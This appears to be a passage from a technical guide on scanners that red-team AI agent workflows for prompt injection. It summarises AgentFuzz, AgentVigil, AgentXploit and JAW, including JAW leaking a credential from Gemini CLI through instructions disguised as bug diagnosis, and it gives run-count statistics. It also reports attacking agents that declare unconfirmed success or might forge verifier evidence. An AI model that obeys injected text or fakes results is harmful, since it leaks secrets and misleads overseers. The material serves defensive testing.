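A scanner also needs protection from the material it scans, since an attacker may have written some of it. This problem is older than language models. A conventional scanner sends requests to a server and puts details from the replies, such as the server's software version, into a report. A hostile server can send a script in place of the version number. If the report is a web page and the scanner copies the script into it without making it harmless, the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the report.

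Valenza and colleagues tested 78 scanning systems and found that 36 were vulnerable to this attack. In Metasploit Pro, a widely used security testing tool, the attack could completely take over the machine running the scan. A scanner for agent workflows has the same weakness if its report displays issue text or model answers as web content instead of plain text.

A scanner can also be harmed by running what it inspects. During one of the July incidents, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installed new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the public registry as safe to install. The package obtained the company's credentials, which the scanner should not have been able to access.

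A scanner that uses a language model can also be attacked through the files it scans, which may contain instructions to ignore a weakness or end the scan. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's open-source scanner AI-Infra-Guard deals with this. A central server accepts scan requests and passes them to worker programs. One module uses fixed rules to find known flaws in running services. Other modules use language models to audit agent tools and add-ons, attack live agents through conversation, and test whether prompts can make a model act against its safety training.

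AI-Infra-Guard audits a tool's source code by gathering information about the project, looking for flaws and then reviewing its findings. A model decides which files to read at each step. The model is instructed to treat file contents and tool responses as data, and never to let them change the audit plan, suppress a finding or end the scan. It is also instructed to watch for instructions hidden by encoding or invisible characters.

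The surrounding program enforces some limits of its own. It adds tool results to the model's history as data, so text in a result can't directly create a task or mark the scan as complete. The file-reading tool works out the true location of each requested file and rejects any outside the project. AI-Infra-Guard scans agent add-ons without ever running them.

These limits stop scanned text from controlling the program directly, but the model still reads the text and decides what to report, so a persuasive passage could lead it to overlook a flaw or finish early. The file-reading limit also doesn't apply to the shell tool that the code auditor uses for searches, so the operating system needs to restrict which files that tool can read.

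In Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard*, the tool's developers explain that version 4.1.9 puts scanned content in a clearly marked block, separate from the instructions. They say this significantly reduces simple and moderate injections, but call it "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". Accuracy also depends on the chosen model, with false positive rates from 1.2% to 18.67% on the team's benchmark.

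The open-source version of the scanner has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can use it. It also holds the keys for every model it evaluates. The team recommends placing it behind separate access control and a firewall.

The static stage needs similar care, because a malicious developer could write documentation that causes the model writing Wang and colleagues' action specifications to omit a prompt input. That would hide every path through that input. A rule-based program could separately list all of an action's declared inputs, so a reviewer can see which ones the model omitted.

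The logs from the live stage contain the scanner's own attacks. If a language model reads those logs to summarise or judge the results, an injection meant for the labelling agent could work on that model. The model reading the logs should therefore have no tools or secrets, and the program that stores the results should take the recorder's log as evidence even when the model's summary contradicts it.

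## Running the attacks and deciding how many attempts are enough

Once a contained copy is ready, the scanner can start testing the inventory. An attack can fail on the first try because the agent never received the injected text, read it and ignored it, or followed it and then tried a command that the workflow forbids. The scanner therefore revises the attack and tries again until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

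### The attack loop

For the label entry in the issue-labelling workflow, the loop could go like this:

1. Choose a starting attack that suits the workflow. Here that means an ordinary report of a spelling mistake, with injected text that asks for the label "safety-check".
2. Open the issue in the copy and let the workflow finish.
3. Check whether the label appeared. If it did, stop searching.
4. If it didn't, read the agent's answer and the trace, which is the record of its tool calls and their results.
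5. Revise the attack to deal with the likely cause, reset the copy and return to step 2, unless the budget has run out.

Step 4 shows what to revise. If the agent's answer includes "safety-check" but the issue never gets the label, the injection worked and the problem is in the script, so rewriting the injected text would waste runs. If the agent mentions the request and declines it, the text reached the agent but needs different wording.

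It is reasonable to let the attacking program read traces when the workflow is public. An outsider attacking the real workflow may not see its trace, but anyone can copy a public workflow and rehearse in private, as adnanthekhan did with Cline's. The finished attack still has to go in through an issue. If outsiders can't copy the workflow, a search with traces overstates what they could do, so the inventory should record what feedback the attacking program had.

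### Telling a near miss from a hopeless attempt

Fuzzing, an older way of testing software, feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new branches of its code, since new branches usually mean new behaviour. *VeriGrey* (2026) argues that new branches are a much weaker signal for agents, whose behaviour depends less on which branches run. The same code may handle a model's request to email a colleague and its request to email a stranger.

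Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, adapted fuzzing to agents with AgentFuzz. It starts from a dangerous function and works backwards through the code that calls it. A language model uses the names of the classes and methods along that path to infer what the tool does, then writes a request that should make the agent use it. After each run, AgentFuzz scores the request in two ways. A language model rates how closely the code that ran matches the intended tool in meaning, and a program counts the steps that remained before the dangerous function. AgentFuzz then revises high-scoring requests, with a penalty for those it has already tried often.

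In a test on 20 open-source applications, AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities, all of which Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand. They added one more that AgentFuzz had missed, then removed parts of the system to see how many of the 35 it would still find:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 34 |
| Score based only on distance in the code | 27 |
| Random choice of which request to revise | 26 |
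| Starting requests only, no revision | 25 |
| Generic starting requests | 19 |

Choosing by distance in the code was barely better than choosing at random, which fits the argument in *VeriGrey*. Starting with generic requests worsened the results most, even though AgentFuzz could still revise those requests.

AgentFuzz also shows that harmless test attacks can make a weakness look easier to exploit than it is. It confirms a weakness with a harmless action, such as printing a number, which a model is unlikely to refuse. When Liu and colleagues substituted harmful commands, all 34 weaknesses remained exploitable, but 14 needed extra prompt-injection techniques and five needed a way around a code sandbox. A scanner that uses harmless substitutes should try to keep whatever might lead the model to refuse the real attack, which is another reason to give fake secrets a realistic format.

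In AgentFuzz's tests, the attacker types requests to the agent directly. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) deals with indirect injection and uses less feedback, because it assumes the attacker can see only whether each attack succeeded. A yes-or-no result gives little guidance, so AgentVigil tries each attack template on many tasks. It scores a template by its success rate, plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier template had failed. When choosing a template to build on, it favours those with high scores but sometimes picks ones that have rarely been tried. A language model then shortens, expands or rephrases the chosen template, combines it with another, or writes a similar one.

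AgentVigil was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal and marks the places where injected text can go. A program checks the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the attack succeeded. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the assistant's model, AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of the tests. AgentVigil's starting collection of attacks succeeded on 63%, and ten rounds of revision raised this to 71%.

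The revised attacks did badly on some other models. Against GPT-4o, AgentVigil's five best templates together succeeded on 22% of the same tests, the same rate as the handwritten attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded on 3%, compared with 12% for the handwritten attacks. These models are old now, but the problem probably persists with newer ones. A scanner that develops its attacks on a cheap model and then tries them once on the deployed model could easily miss a simpler attack that works, so the search should run against the model that the workflow uses.

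### How AgentXploit finds and runs attacks

AgentXploit has two agents, the Analyzer and the Exploiter. The Analyzer keeps a queue of things to investigate and a separate report of the evidence so far. The queue starts with external interfaces, tool definitions, dangerous operations and configuration files. The Analyzer takes the most promising item, searches or reads the code, adds what it learns to the report and updates the queue. It prioritizes evidence that connects a value from an outsider to a dangerous operation or fills a gap in such a path.

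Later steps read the report instead of the full search history, because a long history could fill the model's context (the text it can consider at once) with old file contents. The Analyzer stops when the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

The Exploiter tests the Analyzer's paths by attacking an isolated copy of the workflow through the interface an attacker would use. For an ordinary software flaw, it writes an input, runs it and corrects it based on the errors. For prompt injection, it starts from a collection of attack patterns for workflows in research assistance, code execution and workflow automation. Each pattern has a scenario, a goal and a likely place for the injected text. The Exploiter adapts the closest match to the workflow, and after each failure its next prompt includes the previous attack, the target's response and the permitted trace. It can also spread an attack over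 several places, for example by establishing a cue in one record and using it in a later one.

### Results on 72 known vulnerabilities

Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit on 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects. Each vulnerability had to cause a concrete harm, be testable in a reproducible environment and allow success to be checked automatically. They tested the Analyzer alone, the Exploiter alone with a description of the vulnerability, and the two together with no hints. For comparison, they gave the full task to OpenAI's Codex. Both systems used gpt-5.1-codex, and the figures below are averages over three runs.

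| Test | Direct paths (59) | Indirect paths (13) | All (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer finds the path | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Exploiter succeeds, given the vulnerability | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| AgentXploit, end to end | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Codex, default token limit | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Codex, limit matched to AgentXploit | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

Finding the path was the harder part. In the first run, AgentXploit failed on 29 vulnerabilities, including 20 for which the Analyzer never reported the right path. A perfect Exploiter could have raised the end-to-end rate only to about 72%, while a perfect Analyzer could have raised it to about 88%. A team with a similar scanner would probably gain more from spending an extra week on reading the code than on writing attacks.

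Raising Codex's token limit to match AgentXploit's increased its success rate by about eight points, closing a sizeable part of the original gap between them. Even then, Codex used an average of 76,000 tokens per task against AgentXploit's 108,000, because it often stopped early. AgentXploit took more than twice as long, at about seven and a half minutes per task. The two systems also had different prompts and tool schedules, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining 13-point gap comes from splitting the work between two agents.

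Results also varied a lot between projects. GPT Academic contained 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities, and AgentXploit exploited 19 of those 22 (86%) in the first run. On the other 11 projects, it exploited 24 of 50 (48%), while Codex exploited 14. A team that scans an unfamiliar repository with AgentXploit should probably expect a rate closer to 48% than 86%.

There is little evidence on indirect injection. Only 13 of the vulnerabilities have indirect paths, so AgentXploit's lead over Codex with the matched limit is fewer than three vulnerabilities per run. The "indirect" label also covers ordinary software flaws that an attacker reaches through a document or a tool's result. These figures therefore measure attacks on agent software in general more than whether a model will follow a stranger's instructions.

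### What helps once the entry point is known

AgentDojo tests that more directly because it supplies the injection points and leaves only the attack to write. Liang and colleagues ran the Exploiter on all 629 combinations of user task and attacker goal, with GPT-4.1 as the target model and up to 50 rounds of revision per combination. They also reran AgentVigil and the handwritten attacks in the same environment.

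| Attack method | Banking | Slack | Travel | Workspace | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten attacks | 32.6% | 92.4% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 41.5% |
| AgentVigil | 60.4% | 90.5% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| AgentXploit's Exploiter | 75.0% | 100% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 79.2% |

The Slack tests show little difference between the methods, since even the handwritten attacks nearly always worked. In the travel tests, AgentVigil did worse than the handwritten attacks, while the Exploiter more than doubled their success rate. A team that tried only one method on a travel assistant could have badly misjudged its safety.

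The Exploiter also had more information than AgentVigil, because it could read the target's responses and traces. Liang and colleagues measured how much this helped by hiding both, leaving only the history of attempts and the success signal. The first attempts did about equally well, at 48.0% with responses and traces and 46.2% without. After 50 rounds, the Exploiter reached 79.2% with them but only 69.1% without. They therefore helped mainly with revision, as you would expect if they show why an attempt failed. The 69.1% is the fairer figure to compare with AgentVigil's 52.7%.

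When the Exploiter had to use the same text in every injection location, its success rate fell to 74.9%. Tailoring the text to each location therefore helped only a little, so splitting an attack between the labelling workflow's title and body probably wouldn't raise the success rate much.

The starting attacks mattered most. With a collection drawn from four public sources instead of its own, the Exploiter reached only 49.6% after 50 rounds, hardly better than the full system's first attempt. Revising the attacks did not make up for a poor starting collection, a pattern AgentFuzz had also shown. Liang and colleagues withheld the reusable attack text from the paper for safety reasons, which makes the result harder to repeat and prevents readers from judging how well the collection suits AgentDojo.

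### How JAW tests real workflows

AgentDojo simulates its assistants, while JAW, the system from *Comment and Control*, attacks copies of real GitHub workflows and n8n templates. JAW gathers three kinds of information before it writes an attack.

JAW first works out what would start the agent. A workflow might respond only to comments that begin with a particular phrase, and its scripts and the actions it calls might add further conditions. JAW collects all the conditions along a path and gives them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy every condition. The result is a test event, such as a comment that begins with the required phrase. If JAW can't interpret an essential condition, it marks the path as unknown.

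JAW then runs the workflow with this event and traces the outsider's text into the prompt. It also tests what the agent's tools can do by replacing the model's response with a tool call of its own, which the agent's software handles as usual. This shows whether the software would permit the call, regardless of whether the model could be persuaded to make it.

The attack stage uses the same technique. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an injected text and a plan of the tool calls it should cause. JAW first tests the plan by inserting the calls directly. If the software blocks them, JAW revises the plan without running the whole workflow. If they go through, JAW runs the whole workflow to see whether the injected text makes the agent's model choose those calls. When the attack fails, JAW scores it by how much of the plan the agent completed, so two of four planned calls gives a score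 of 0.5. JAW prioritizes attacks with higher scores for revision.

This separation was useful against the official GitHub action for Google's Gemini CLI. The workflow labelled the outsider's text as untrusted and allowed the agent only a short list of commands. The obvious commands for finding a credential were forbidden or returned a copy with the credential removed. JAW found another way to get it using only permitted commands. It disguised the instructions as routine bug diagnosis and had the agent post the credential in a comment. Google has fixed the flaw.

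*Comment and Control* compares versions of JAW to see which information mattered. It tests them on nine combinations of action and model, with three trials of up to ten attempts for each combination.

| Information available to JAW | Combinations attacked successfully |
|---|---|
| Test event only | 1 of 9 |
| Plus the condition that starts the agent | 8 of 9 |
| Plus how the prompt is built | 5 of 9 |
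| Plus what the tools can do (full JAW) | 9 of 9 |

Knowing how to start the agent made the biggest difference, as expected, since an attack can't work if the agent never reads it. Extra information about the prompt shouldn't make an attack harder, so the drop from eight to five may be chance, given only three trials per combination. The full system is clearly better than the weakest version, but the order of the two in between is uncertain.

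Of two general methods for getting models to break their rules, one succeeded on two of the nine combinations and the other on three, all involving an action without strong restrictions in its code. Where the software did restrict the tools, persuading the model wasn't enough. On that less restricted action, one of the general methods needed fewer attempts than JAW for two of the three models. A scanner could therefore try a low-effort general attack first on workflows with few restrictions and save the full analysis for the others.

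### Which of JAW's findings came from actual runs

JAW examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and 9,154 n8n templates. *Comment and Control* counts 4,174 of the workflows and eight of the templates as hijackable. The 4,174 are 3.7% of all the workflows examined, many of which don't use an agent, so the share among agent workflows must be higher.

The paper lists 11 of these as representative cases. Under its definition, each needed a complete attack that achieved a harmful effect.

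| Workflow or template | Agent | Model | Attacker's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| streamlit | Cursor CLI | Codex 5.3 | Labelled issue |
| langflow | Codeflash | Undisclosed | Pull request |
| modelcontextprotocol/servers | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Issue comment |
| liam | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Pull request |
| run-gemini-cli | Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Issue comment |
| opencode | OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Issue comment |
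| OpenHands | OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | Issue comment |
| qwen-code-action | Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-480 | Issue comment |
| ask-bonk | OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Issue comment |
| Chat-with-DB (n8n) | n8n agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chat message |
| Cybersecurity-Bot (n8n) | n8n agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Telegram message |

The attacks on all nine GitHub workflows leaked credentials. The two n8n attacks led to SQL injection (unauthorised database commands) and to commands running on the host machine. None of the 11 workflows uses the Codex action, so these results don't answer the question about the labelling workflow.

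The team ran these tests on copies of the workflows. It placed each GitHub workflow in a private repository with fake secrets and ran it on the team's own machines. For n8n, it used isolated installations with fake credentials or local services. Real deployments may differ, but responses to the team's reports give the findings some outside support. Those it notified sent seven acknowledgements and made seven fixes or mitigations, and companies including GitHub, Google and Anthropic paid bounties.

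*Comment and Control* does not report how many of the 4,174 workflows JAW attacked individually. JAW could have attacked them all. The stage that records the prompt and tests the tools takes about eight minutes and costs $0.62 per workflow, or about 23 days of machine time and $2,600 for all of them, and the attack stage usually finishes within an hour. But the findings involve only 15 widely used actions, and a flaw in one action can affect every workflow that uses it in the same way, so some of the 4,174 may have been counted because they resemble a workflow that JAW did attack. I would treat the 11 listed cases as confirmed attacks and the total as a rougher estimate of how widespread the problem is.

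The total is also hard to compare with the 496 weaknesses from TaintAWI. JAW's threat model includes workflows that only a maintainer can start, because an outsider can hide text where the maintainer won't notice it, or edit an issue after the maintainer has checked it. TaintAWI treats such paths as guarded and excludes them.

### How many runs a fixed attack needs

JAW's experiments stopped after ten attempts because preliminary tests of up to a hundred attempts had shown diminishing gains. AgentXploit allowed 50 rounds on AgentDojo. A tester can't tell from either number how much a series of failures proves, so it helps to start with the simple case of one attack that never changes.

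Suppose an attack has a chance p of working in any single run, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of seeing at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table gives the number of runs needed to reach a given chance of at least one success.

| Success chance per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for 80% | Runs for 95% |
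|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 10% | 7 | 16 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 |

Five runs will usually catch an attack that works half the time, but more often than not they will miss one that works one time in ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the less reliable attack.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a string of failures. After n failures and no successes, the limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). If p were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Thirty failures put p below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%. The approximation is rough when n is small. The exact limit is 26% after ten failures and 63% after three, so three failed runs are compatible with an attack that works more than half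 the time.

A low success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Thirty failed attempts don't rule out a success rate of 5%, and at that rate an outsider who opened 20 issues would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone can open issues for the labelling workflow, although a maintainer might notice 20 strange ones. The same 5% is much less worrying for a path that an outsider can try only once.

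All of this assumes that the runs are independent. If the model's settings make it give nearly the same answer every time, 29 runs may be little better than one. Leftover files or memory can also let one run affect the next, which is another reason to reset the copy. A run that crashed before the agent read the issue doesn't count as an attempt.

An average success rate over many tasks doesn't fit the formula either. The Exploiter's first attempts on AgentDojo succeeded on 48% of the tests. If every test had a 48% chance on each attempt, five attempts would have succeeded on 96% of them. But 50 rounds of revision reached only 79.2%, so some tests must be easy for this attacker and others close to impossible. AgentXploit's 59.3% is also an average. With three tries at each vulnerability, the success rate could be anywhere from 59%, if the same ones are exploited every time, to 93%, if all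 of them are equally hard.

### Why failures do not rule out a better attack

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate p only for one particular text against one particular workflow, because each text has its own p. After 59 failures with one attack, a tester can be fairly confident that it works less than 5% of the time, but a reworded version may still work on the first try. Wu and colleagues repeatedly saw ChainFuzzer's altered attacks succeed where the originals had failed.

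Repeating an attack more often doesn't show whether a reworded version would work. Three hundred failures put a much tighter limit on the success rate of the exact text tested, but a tester has to run other attacks to learn how often they succeed.

The rule of three doesn't apply to the individual attempts in an adaptive search, because each attempt differs from the last. It can apply to whole searches. Suppose a team runs the same 50-round search ten times, each time from the beginning and without any memory of earlier searches. If all ten fail, the chance that another such search would succeed is probably below 26%. That result would take 500 runs and would still cover only this attacking program with these starting attacks. A person with a new idea, or a newer model in the attacker's role, could do better.

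Searching also makes successful attacks look more reliable than they are. If a search tries 50 versions of an attack and each has a 2% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one works, so a success may be luck. To estimate how often that version works, the tester should rerun the same text several times and leave the original success out of the count.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

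A team with a fixed number of runs has to choose between testing many candidates and testing fewer candidates more times each. Suppose the team has 600 runs, one candidate in five is a real weakness, and the attack on a real weakness works in 10% of runs. These invented numbers illustrate how the choice depends on the effort needed to prepare each candidate.

| Runs per candidate | Weaknesses found if preparation is free | Weaknesses found if preparation costs as much as 10 runs |
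|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

If preparing a candidate takes no work and there are always more candidates, it is best to try each one once, because every repeat adds less than the one before as some of the attacks have already succeeded. If preparing a candidate takes as much work as ten runs, about ten runs each is best. Entries for the same workflow can share one copy and one set of fake secrets, so a team can spread its runs across many of them. A new workflow needs a new copy, so it makes sense to do more runs on it before moving to another.

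AgentFuzz used a simpler rule and tested every dangerous function call for five minutes, for a total of 69 hours. Liu and colleagues later checked 83 of the calls where it had found nothing. In 94% of them, a user had no control over the input, so no number of attempts would have worked. A scanner that traced the input first could have spent most of that time on other calls.

Equal shares are also wasteful because early runs give some idea of which candidates are promising. Suppose the team has 50 prepared candidates and the same 600 runs. It could use them in three stages:

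- 300 runs for a first pass, with six different attacks on each candidate
- 200 runs for the ten candidates with the most progress or the most serious possible harm, at 20 each
- 100 runs to repeat the attacks that succeeded and for runs with harmless input

If each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, six attempts will find the weakness 98% of the time. If the chance is 10%, six attempts will find it only 47% of the time, and 20 more raise that to 94%. The second stage should include some dangerous candidates that showed no progress, because six failures are too few for a team to move on from a path to a publishing key. The labelling workflow's label entry doesn't need the extra runs, since even a reliable attack there does little harm.

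Within each stage, the tester should vary the attack until a version works, and only then repeat it. If somebody has already used an attack against a similar workflow, though, the team needs to know whether that exact text works on its own system, and repeating it 59 times could be a sensible use of the budget.

When a candidate uses up its share of runs, its entry becomes "not reproduced". The entry should give both the number of runs and the number of distinct attacks, because sixty failed runs of one text leave the next tester different things to try than one failed run of each of sixty texts.

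## Telling a real success from a false confirmation

When the label "safety-check" appears on an issue about a spelling mistake, the attack loop stops and records a success, but the tester knows only that a check gave a positive result. The agent may have picked the label regardless of the injected text, or the test copy may lack something that would stop the attack in production. The tester has to rule out such explanations before marking the entry "confirmed".

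### Six causes of a false confirmation

| Cause | Example | Sign that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The effect also happens without the attack | The labelling agent sometimes picks "safety-check" for ordinary issues | The label also appears in clean runs |
| The agent only says it acted | The agent's answer mentions sending a token, but it never made a connection | The recorder's log is empty |
| The judging model makes a mistake | The judge reads a refusal that quotes the attack and marks it as a success | A person or program that checks the same run disagrees |
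| The copy is easier to attack than the real workflow | The testers removed an approval step or gave the attacking account extra access | The attack fails once they restore the original settings |
| A simulated tool accepts too much | A simulated issue tracker adds a label that doesn't exist | The real tool rejects the same call |
| The scanner triggers its own marker | A log viewer opens a link in the injected text, and the recorder logs the visit | The request came from the scanner's address, or arrived after the agent had stopped |

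Clean runs catch the first of these but can miss the others. In the log viewer example, the clean issue contains no link, so the recorder logs nothing and the comparison makes the attack look successful.

A guard missing from the test copy can affect many findings at once. Liang and colleagues checked seven of their successful attacks against ten rules from a public rule set for web firewalls, and four matched at least one rule. A firewall with those rules might have blocked the four in production, although an attacker could try rewording them. A test copy without the firewall would confirm all seven. A behaviour that testers can reproduce may still not be a vulnerability, as with the 20 guarded or limited behaviours in Cui's tests.

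Testers can avoid some marker errors by choosing a better marker. AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner, uses two kinds. To test whether an agent will fetch an address it shouldn't, the scanner puts a random string at a web address and asks the agent to visit it. The string isn't in the request, so an agent that repeats it has almost certainly fetched the page. To test indirect injection, the scanner uses a document with a hidden instruction to end the reply with a fixed phrase. An agent could print that phrase without obeying the instruction, while quoting the document or warning the user about it. Yang and colleagues rate this evidence as only "semi-objective". A tester could improve it by splitting the phrase into two parts for the agent to join, so the complete phrase never appears in the document.

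When auditing live tools, AI-Infra-Guard similarly judges the tool's response and ignores the scanner's own input. In a database attack, for example, a response containing the database's contents is a finding. The attempt itself doesn't count, nor does a response that merely repeats the request.

### What the verifier can observe

The verifier should look for changes in the test copy, because the agent's answer is only a claim about them. The verifiers in AgentXploit's benchmark check a protected file, the state of a database, an outgoing request or the side effect of a command, depending on the vulnerability. Each kind of evidence has limits:

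| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The attacker has a copy of the planted secret | How the attacker got it |
| Database or repository state | The label is on the issue | Whether the injected text caused it |
| Outgoing requests | The planted token reached the recorder | Which program sent it |
| Tool logs | The agent's software ran a command | Whether the command worked |

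Two kinds of evidence together are often much stronger than one. If the recorder receives the planted token a second after the tool log shows the agent sending it, the token is unlikely to have come from the scanner's own log viewer.

The attacking program must not control any of this evidence. If an attacking agent learns that success means a certain file exists, it may create the file itself. In the GPT Academic task, the verifier also checks that a proof file exists and that the flag in it has the right format, but an attacker could pass both checks with an invented string. A matching flag is good evidence only if the attacker can't change the target's copy or read it in a way an outsider couldn't.

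AgentXploit therefore divides the work between three programs. The Analyzer can read the repository but can't send attacks. The Exploiter can also send attacks through the interface an outsider would use, but it can't read the target's protected files or data. The verifier alone decides whether the attack succeeded. It can read the protected files and data when necessary, and it doesn't attack anything.

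The verifier needs testing too. Liang and colleagues ran a known exploit for every vulnerability in the benchmark and kept the task only if the verifier could tell the real outcome from a plausible but incorrect report. A team scanning a new workflow has no known exploit, but it can produce the effect of a successful attack by hand. For the labelling workflow, a tester could add the "safety-check" label to one issue, then leave another issue unlabelled and post a comment on it claiming that the label is there. The verifier should report a success only for the issue with the label.

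AgentXploit's end-to-end score also requires the successful attack to match a path the Analyzer reported. Otherwise, the system could find one weakness, exploit an easier one in the same repository and receive credit for both. An attack inventory needs the same rule. If an attack meant for the label command instead makes the agent leak a token, the tester has found something more serious, but the label entry remains untested.

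### What a negative verdict means

Each verifier in AgentXploit's benchmark checks for a single outcome, so a real attack with a different result counts as a failure. The same problem affects the audit of AgentXploit's five candidates for OpenHands. Precision was 40% if only the benchmark's targets count, and 60% if a real issue outside its scope counts too. Liang and colleagues report both figures because an issue can be real even if the benchmark doesn't cover it.

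Sometimes the verifier can't reach a verdict, for example because the model provider blocked the response or the run crashed. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, review automated security testing tools and describe building such a system. They found that PyRIT, an open-source tool for attacking language models, recorded an attack as failed when it couldn't evaluate the attempt. This can make the tested system look safer than it is, because a provider may be more likely to block a response when the attack is working.

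Suppose a test detects 80% of working attacks in the runs it can score, but it can't score 30% of the runs in which an attack succeeds. If the scanner counts those unscoreable runs as failed attacks, its detection rate falls to 56%. Noumi and colleagues recommend recording "unscoreable" as a separate outcome. In the inventory, an unscoreable run shouldn't count as one of the attempts used to support a "not reproduced" status.

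### When the agent declares itself finished

An attacking agent's own report is poor evidence of success. Liang and colleagues examined all 216 Codex runs with the default token limit. The verifier confirmed a success in 83. In another 92, Codex declared that it had finished, but the verifier had confirmed nothing. The remaining runs ended because the token budget ran out (29) or a tool or runtime error occurred (12).

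If a scanner had treated every completion Codex declared as a working attack, it would have reported 175 successes, 92 of them (53%) unconfirmed. Codex did not necessarily make a false claim of success in all 92 cases, since it may have finished by reporting a different weakness or stopped because it had run out of ideas.

An attacking agent that stops too soon can also miss a real attack. Of the 92 runs, 88 ended with part of the token budget unused, and the median run had 42% left. A scanner can tell the agent that the verifier has not confirmed a success and ask it to continue. That message should contain only the verdict, because details of the check could help the agent pass it without carrying out the attack.

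### When a language model is the judge

A program can check whether a label exists, but it can't easily decide whether a summary has become misleading or a reply reveals something confidential. Scanners often have a second language model judge such cases.

Noumi and colleagues' testing tool reported many successful attacks on a model, but when they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The scorer had counted these as successes because it searched for the phrase. A language model used as the scorer should make this mistake less often than a text search, but it can still misread a quotation, treat an agent's claim to have acted as proof, or follow an injected instruction in the response.

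AI-Infra-Guard gives figures on how much such judgements depend on the model. Yang and colleagues used nine models, all with the same audit instructions, to inspect agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The false positive rate, or the share of clean skills flagged, ranged from 1.20% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.67% with GPT 5.5. However, GPT 5.5 found 98.97% of the bad skills, compared with 96.41% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

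These rates probably come from a fairly small test. The full benchmark has 5,520 samples, which Help Net Security reports were labelled by hand, but the published rates for all nine models fit a set of 166 clean skills and 390 bad ones. If so, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged two clean skills and GPT 5.5 flagged 31. Two out of 166 could come from a true rate of about 4%, so the best result is less certain than "1.20%" suggests. The gap between the two models is still much too large to be chance.

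The skill scanner decides whether a package looks malicious, whereas a judge of live attacks has to decide whether a specific effect occurred. The judge reads the record of a run that the workflow scanner itself attacked, so hostile text is present whether or not the attack worked. It may also have a recorder's log or a list of labels to help. Because the tasks differ, the judge's error rate could be higher or lower than the skill scanner's. Still, changing the model can change the error rate many times over, even with the same instructions.

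A team should therefore measure its judge's accuracy on its own runs. It can collect runs in which it knows the attack failed and count how many the judge marks as successes. These should include refusals that quote the attack and answers that falsely claim success. If the judge made no mistakes on about 150 such runs, the rule of three would put its false confirmation rate below 2% at 95% confidence. The team needs to repeat this test after it changes the judging model.

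### Comparing attack runs with clean runs

A program can check the labelling workflow by reading the labels, so a judging model is unnecessary. The check still requires clean runs for comparison, because the agent sometimes picks wrong labels even without an injection.

Suppose a tester opens the spelling-mistake issue 20 times with the injected text and 20 times without it. The agent applies "safety-check" in five of the attack runs and none of the clean runs. If the injected text had no effect, those five labels could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all five would land in the attack runs is:

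C(20,5) / C(40,5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 0.024

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The calculation is a one-sided Fisher exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large in the expected direction if the attack has no effect. The result, 0.024, is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so it is reasonable evidence that the injected text made a difference.

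With four labels instead of five, the probability is 4,845 / 91,390, or about 0.053, just above the limit. A difference of one run shouldn't decide whether there is a finding, so the tester should treat both results as promising and collect more data. Extra clean runs also help, since four labels in 20 attack runs against none in 40 clean runs gives a probability of about 0.010. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result falls below 0.05 makes a false confirmation more likely.

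If the agent also makes the mistake in clean runs, the attack has to succeed more often to stand out:

| Wrong labels in 20 clean runs | Wrong labels in 20 attack runs | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.032 |

Choosing an issue where the agent almost never picks "safety-check" by itself therefore saves many runs.

Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of how reliable the attack is. Five successes in 20 runs is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

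The tester should alternate attack runs with clean runs. The labelling workflow doesn't pin the model version, so if all the attacks ran on Monday and all the clean runs on Tuesday, an overnight model update could explain a difference in their results.

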